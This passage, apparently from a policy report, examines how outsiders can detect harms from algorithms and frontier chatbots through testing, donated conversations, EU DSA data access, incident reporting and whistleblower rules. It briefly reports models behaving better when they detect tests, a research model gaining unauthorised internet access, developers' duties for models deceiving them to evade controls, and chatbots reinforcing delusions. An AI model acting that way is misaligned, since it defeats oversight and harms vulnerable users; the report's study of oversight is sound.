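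Seven other harms could be detected only by comparing many people or counting outcomes. For example, no single patient's case could have shown that the health algorithm favoured white patients. Four of the seven took about three years or more to detect, and the facial-analysis errors took at least nine months. For the other two, there is no useful minimum. The three benefits systems fall between these and the harms a single case could reveal, because one letter could prove a mistake but not that the rule behind it was faulty.

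Truncation explains some of this gap, because five of the eight quick cases involve recent chatbots, whose slower harms may not have surfaced yet. It can't explain the whole gap, because the other three are Facebook cases that began between 2014 and 2020, long enough ago for slower harms to have surfaced.

Detection also depends on whether the people harmed can notice anything wrong. The Dutch parents could see the demands for repayment but not their risk scores, and the discrimination in the scoring model took almost three years longer to emerge. Noticing may still not be enough if the authorities trust the software more than they trust the victim. Britain's Post Office prosecuted more than 700 sub-postmasters over shortfalls shown by its Horizon accounting system, in use since 1999. Bajaj notes that the system's faults went undetected for years because the audits treated its output as correct.

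When a system's output is public, a suspicion is easy to check, but someone has to suspect a problem first. Grok's images provoked an outcry within two weeks because the people in them could see what it had done. A shopper who sees an Amazon product at the top of the search results has no reason to feel wronged, so Amazon's preference for its own brands may have gone unreported for up to 13 years, even though those results were just as public.

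When the evidence isn't public, speed depends on who holds the data and whether they will share it. ProPublica could request the COMPAS scores, and a hospital already had its patients' test results, but the public had to wait for a leak to learn what the angry-face reaction did. In Jordan, officials refused to release the poverty indicators Takaful uses, so Human Rights Watch relied heavily on interviews.

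Public notice can remove the delay in detecting harm. Missouri announced an algorithm for allocating home care before using it. Before it made any decisions, legal-aid organisations and researchers asked home-care nurses to fill in the assessments for 1,200 patients and estimated how the algorithm would affect those patients.

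## What outsiders can monitor in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and the products built on them. A frontier model can answer every user differently, usually in private, and its developer may use it inside the company before anyone else can try it. Most routes to detection therefore work less well than they did on Facebook's adverts or Michigan's fraud findings, though the difference is much larger for some routes than for others.

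### Testing a product that keeps changing

Anyone can open an account with a chatbot and ask it questions, so testing is still the easiest method for outsiders. One difficulty is that the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a question 2% of the time. A tester who asks once will probably see nothing wrong. She would have to ask 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous reply at least once.

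Outsiders can test frontier models on a large scale. On 31 August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published an evaluation of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models from eight developers, or about four conversations for each user with each variant. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

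Older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest ones. The newer models almost never encouraged suicide, but some would still help with a farewell note if the user presented it as a writing task. Many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult cases, so these percentages are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often real users get such replies.

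Testers usually reach a model through its developer interface, while most people use an app that may add its own instructions and safeguards. Transluce needed special access from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to compare the apps with the developer interfaces. The apps were generally no safer, apart from showing banners that pointed to crisis services. Transluce couldn't make this comparison for the older models, because the companies had already removed them from their apps. A researcher who learns in 2026 how ChatGPT responded to someone in early 2025 therefore can't put the same questions to the same product.

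Companies also change versions without notice. The flattering GPT-4o update was live for about four days, so a tester asking a fixed set of questions weekly would have had a three-in-seven chance of missing it. Testers could avoid this by asking the questions daily. Keeping the answers would also help them date a harm that someone else discovers later.

Outsiders who test a chatbot's answers about weapons risk having their accounts banned, because they look much like people who want a weapon. Models also increasingly detect tests, and may behave better in them than with real users.

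### Donated conversations

ChatGPT users can download their whole history, and a growing number have agreed to share theirs with researchers. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) used the histories of 36 American undergraduates, who received $10 each. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed the histories of 300 people, who obtained them through their right of access under EU privacy law. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated 202,590 conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used a commercial supplier to get ChatGPT and Gemini histories from people who had agreed to share them for payment.

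The rarer the harm, the larger these samples need to be. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was 1.2 million people, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so the same share would now be 1.8 million people, but the share may have changed since the 2025 estimate.

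The formula for rare harms gives the number of randomly chosen users needed for a 95% chance of including at least one such person in a given week:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0015) ≈ 1,996

With one week of data from each donor, a sample of 300 would have a 36% chance of including at least one user who had such a conversation, and a sample of 1,252 would have an 85% chance. Full histories improve these odds because they cover many weeks. If a different 0.15% of users had such conversations every week, 7.8% of regular users would have one within a year, and 37 donors would be enough for a 95% chance. If the same people had them every week, researchers would still need 1,996 donors. The actual number needed must be between these two figures.

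But a conversation about suicide isn't itself a harm caused by the chatbot. Suppose that one in 100 users who have such conversations gets a dangerous reply in a given week. At the 2025 figures, that would be 12,000 people, or about 1 in 67,000 of all users. Researchers would need a week of data from roughly 200,000 donors to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

Donors are also not a random sample. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on an earlier study in which 767 of the 2,884 regular ChatGPT users recruited (27%) finished the study and donated their histories. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 participants donated their conversations from Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Compared with participants who did not donate, they tended to have lower well-being and to disclose more to the chatbot,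 but the most intensive users were less likely to donate. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, a statistical method that can account even for unmeasured differences between donors and other people, but only if its assumptions about those differences hold.

The donors could also remove sensitive passages before sending their chats. This is fair to them, but those may be the passages that someone looking for harm most needs. People who have died also cannot volunteer their chats.

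Removing names may not be enough to protect people who donate their chats. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines what anonymised chat histories from 1,057 donors can still reveal about them. For 212 people in India, the data also included Google and YouTube records.

### Conversations anyone can read

Scraping loses the most effectiveness, because there is usually no public page to copy. The Grok images were an exception, because the chatbot posted them on a social network. Some people also publish their own conversations. In the summer of 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link appeared in Google's search results, and OpenAI removed the option that had made them searchable.

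Researchers have also built public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, which gives people free use of a chatbot if they agree to let researchers publish what they type. The version that *Bowling with ChatGPT* used for comparison has about 4.8 million conversations from 2.6 million users, or fewer than two each on average. The donated histories contained longer conversations over longer periods, so they are better suited to studying harms that develop over weeks, although there are far fewer of them. People who know that strangers will read their messages probably also leave out what they most want to keep private.

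### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

Legal access could get around these limits, at least in Europe. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (VLOSE) under the DSA, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the Commission gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet the additional duties. News reports give earlier deadlines, either the end of November (Stanciuc, 2026) or the end of December (PPC Land, 2026).

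From then on, researchers can apply through the Irish regulator for OpenAI's internal data under Article 40(4). They could ask for the results of trials like the one in which users liked the flattering update, or for the share of conversations that OpenAI's software flags for suicidal content, broken down by age and model version. Regulators had approved no applications for any company's data by mid-September 2026, so researchers may wait a long time.

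It is also unclear whether the designation covers ordinary chat. The designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the figure behind it, 159.1 million monthly EU users, counts only search users. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. If the Commission treats ChatGPT the same way, researchers could study false answers about an election when ChatGPT had searched the web for them, but probably not a teenager's private conversation about suicide.

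There are good arguments for a wider reading. The legal scholar Marco Bassini points out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the designation refers simply to "ChatGPT". The European Commission says its powers extend to "any related system" where applicable, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one. Separating search from chat would also be awkward. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, observes that users no longer choose a search mode, because the system now triggers web searches automatically. Some answers in a conversation may therefore use search while others don't.

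Another open question is what counts as "publicly accessible" data under Article 40(12). On a social network, this mostly means posts. For a chatbot, it could mean only pages that anyone can open, such as conversations shared by link, or it could also include the chatbot's answers, since anyone can get one by asking.

The second reading would matter a great deal to testers. In Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025), Daphne Keller argues that a platform can't avoid Article 40(12) by banning scraping in its terms of service, and cites the Commission's cases against X, AliExpress and Temu. She was writing about platforms, but if the same reasoning covers a chatbot's answers, OpenAI could not use its terms to stop qualified researchers from sending its chatbot thousands of automated questions. OpenAI could reply that an answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it,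 so there is no data to access. Private conversations would probably be excluded on either reading, since Keller notes that Facebook's private messages fell outside that platform's designation.

The DSA will also require OpenAI to publish an archive of the adverts it shows in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced these adverts in 31 markets on 24 August 2026. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which they want their adverts to appear. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the archive to include these hints, because they would show whether a company can ask to advertise to someone describing symptoms of an illness. OpenAI could object that the law covers adverts aimed at groups of people, whereas the hints describe conversations.

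If OpenAI breaks these rules, a penalty will probably take years. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) puts the typical length of a DSA investigation at 18 to 24 months. The shopping site Temu was fined two years after its designation, according to PPC Land. At that pace, a fine for OpenAI would come in the second half of 2028.

### Incidents that companies must report

Some new laws require AI companies to report serious incidents without being asked. The table also includes the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire in the United States.

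| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market-surveillance authorities | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
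| California's SB 53, incidents | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California's SB 53, imminent danger to life | Frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| White House accord | Outside auditors of six companies | Unclear | Companies must hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

Article 55 is more relevant here than Article 73, because a general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. A July 2026 amendment also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then.

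The EU and California define incidents very differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* explains that the EU counts an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, but generally not a near miss. A death like Adam Raine's could qualify if it happened in the EU, but the company would first have to accept that its chatbot had probably contributed.

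California's definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It also covers injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model. None of the chatbot harms in the record, including the Tumbler Ridge shooting, would clearly meet this definition. Developers must report one kind of event even if no one has been hurt, when a model outside a test deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition.

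These incident reports go to officials, not the public, so their dates don't count as detection dates. California exempts them from its public-records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Companies also only have to report incidents they notice. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

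Secrecy can encourage people to report incidents, though. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that few reporting systems work well for both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because people report less when they fear a fine. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes and recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. US aviation, for example, has at least eight voluntary schemes for different groups of workers, and one study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported. Nothing comparable exists for chatbots, and the total number of chatbot incidents is unknown.

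The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as the six companies that must hire auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. No date for a first audit report seems to be public. An auditor could see far more than a tester can, but only if the company hands over the right data, which Meta did not do for the reviewer of its housing adverts.

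### Protection for AI companies' employees

Employees can reveal what a company doesn't report, and California's SB 53 has protected some of them since January 2026. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and who reasonably believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

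SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, and its threshold for catastrophic risk excludes most of the harms found so far. If one of the OpenAI employees who debated telling the police about the Tumbler Ridge suspect had gone to the attorney general, the act would probably not have applied, because it does not count a danger from one armed person as a catastrophic risk. Other California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but it isn't obvious that OpenAI's decision was illegal.

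The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports. The rules protect people in more kinds of jobs than SB 53 does, but only if they suspect a breach of the law.

### Proposals to make outside research easier

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue them or close their accounts for testing a model in good faith. Without that promise, a researcher who finds a dangerous answer may lose the account she needs to check it.

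Companies can object that criminals would pose as researchers. A university or independent body could vet researchers first, and the promise would not require a company to let its model answer dangerous questions. But if vetting showed a company which accounts belong to testers, the company could treat them differently. The vetting body could keep the list to itself and reveal a name only when a researcher appeals a ban. This seems workable, although the company could still suspend an account for a few days during the appeal.

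Transluce's agreements with three developers went further than a safe harbour would, because they included access that ordinary users don't have. Transluce published a template of the agreements, so others can see what conditions it accepted, but the developers could still refuse other applicants.

Longpre and others then proposed shared flaw reporting in 2025. A researcher would describe a flaw on a standard form, and a central body would pass it to every company whose model might have the same problem. This would save time, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

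Publishing such prompts could help attackers. Software security researchers have long handled this problem by telling the company first and publishing after an agreed period. This works less well for AI, because a company can't always remove a behaviour as it would fix a line of code. Microsoft's first corrections to Copilot, for example, changed little. The delay would therefore need a fixed end date, or a company could keep a flaw secret by failing to fix it.

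Companies could also publish more statistics about how people use their models. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a way of doing this while protecting users' privacy. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. Staff see descriptions of the remaining groups instead of the conversations.

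Discarding small groups protects people with unusual problems from exposure, but it also hides rare harms. Suppose a harm appears in 100 of a million conversations, spread evenly over ten topics. If the software discards every group with fewer than 50 conversations, all 100 will disappear. Outsiders could instead ask the company to count a harm they have defined in advance, across all topics, and publish only the total. They would need to know what to look for, as they do when applying for data under Article 40.

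A single total can also be badly wrong. OpenAI called its 0.15% figure the result of an "initial analysis", as Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025) reports. Suppose the true share was 0.05%, and the software found all of those users but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 others. The result would be

0.05% + 0.1% × 99.95% ≈ 0.15%

so software that was right about 99.9% of users would still have tripled the true figure. It could also have missed people and made the figure too low. The same caution applies to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which Platformer converts into 560,000 people. An outside team could check the method by having clinicians read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations in a secure environment.

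Some outside researchers already have limited access to data on how people use chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots. Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic, and released a version that protects users' privacy.

Even an accurate count of people in crisis doesn't show whether a company's safeguards work. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered both that report and the failed alerts.

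### Models that only employees use

All these proposals assume that the public can use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an incident involving a research model that the public could not use. The model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. OpenAI published this account in November. If nobody had reported the pause earlier, the public learned of it from the company between six and ten weeks after it began. OpenAI was quicker to disclose a different pause, affecting some of its reinforcement learning, which it announced on 18 August, according to Axios.

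Outsiders had few ways of discovering the September incident except through employees willing to speak. They had no accounts to test the research model, and its only users were OpenAI's staff, who could not simply donate their conversations. The owner of a website that the model visited might have had a record of the visit but no reason to connect it with OpenAI. Article 40 might not have helped even if it had already applied to ChatGPT, because a research model is not part of the service that people in the EU use.

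As OpenAI describes it, the incident was a near miss, so the EU's definition of a serious incident would probably not cover it. California's definition would cover it only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk. Only OpenAI has enough information to judge that.

OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It says it also reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. Outsiders can't test any of this the way they could test Facebook's promise to stop recommending political groups.

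Under SB 53, large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. For an incident on 20 September, a quarterly summary could arrive as late as December, after OpenAI's own account. The public can't request the summary, and each company decides what its assessment covers.
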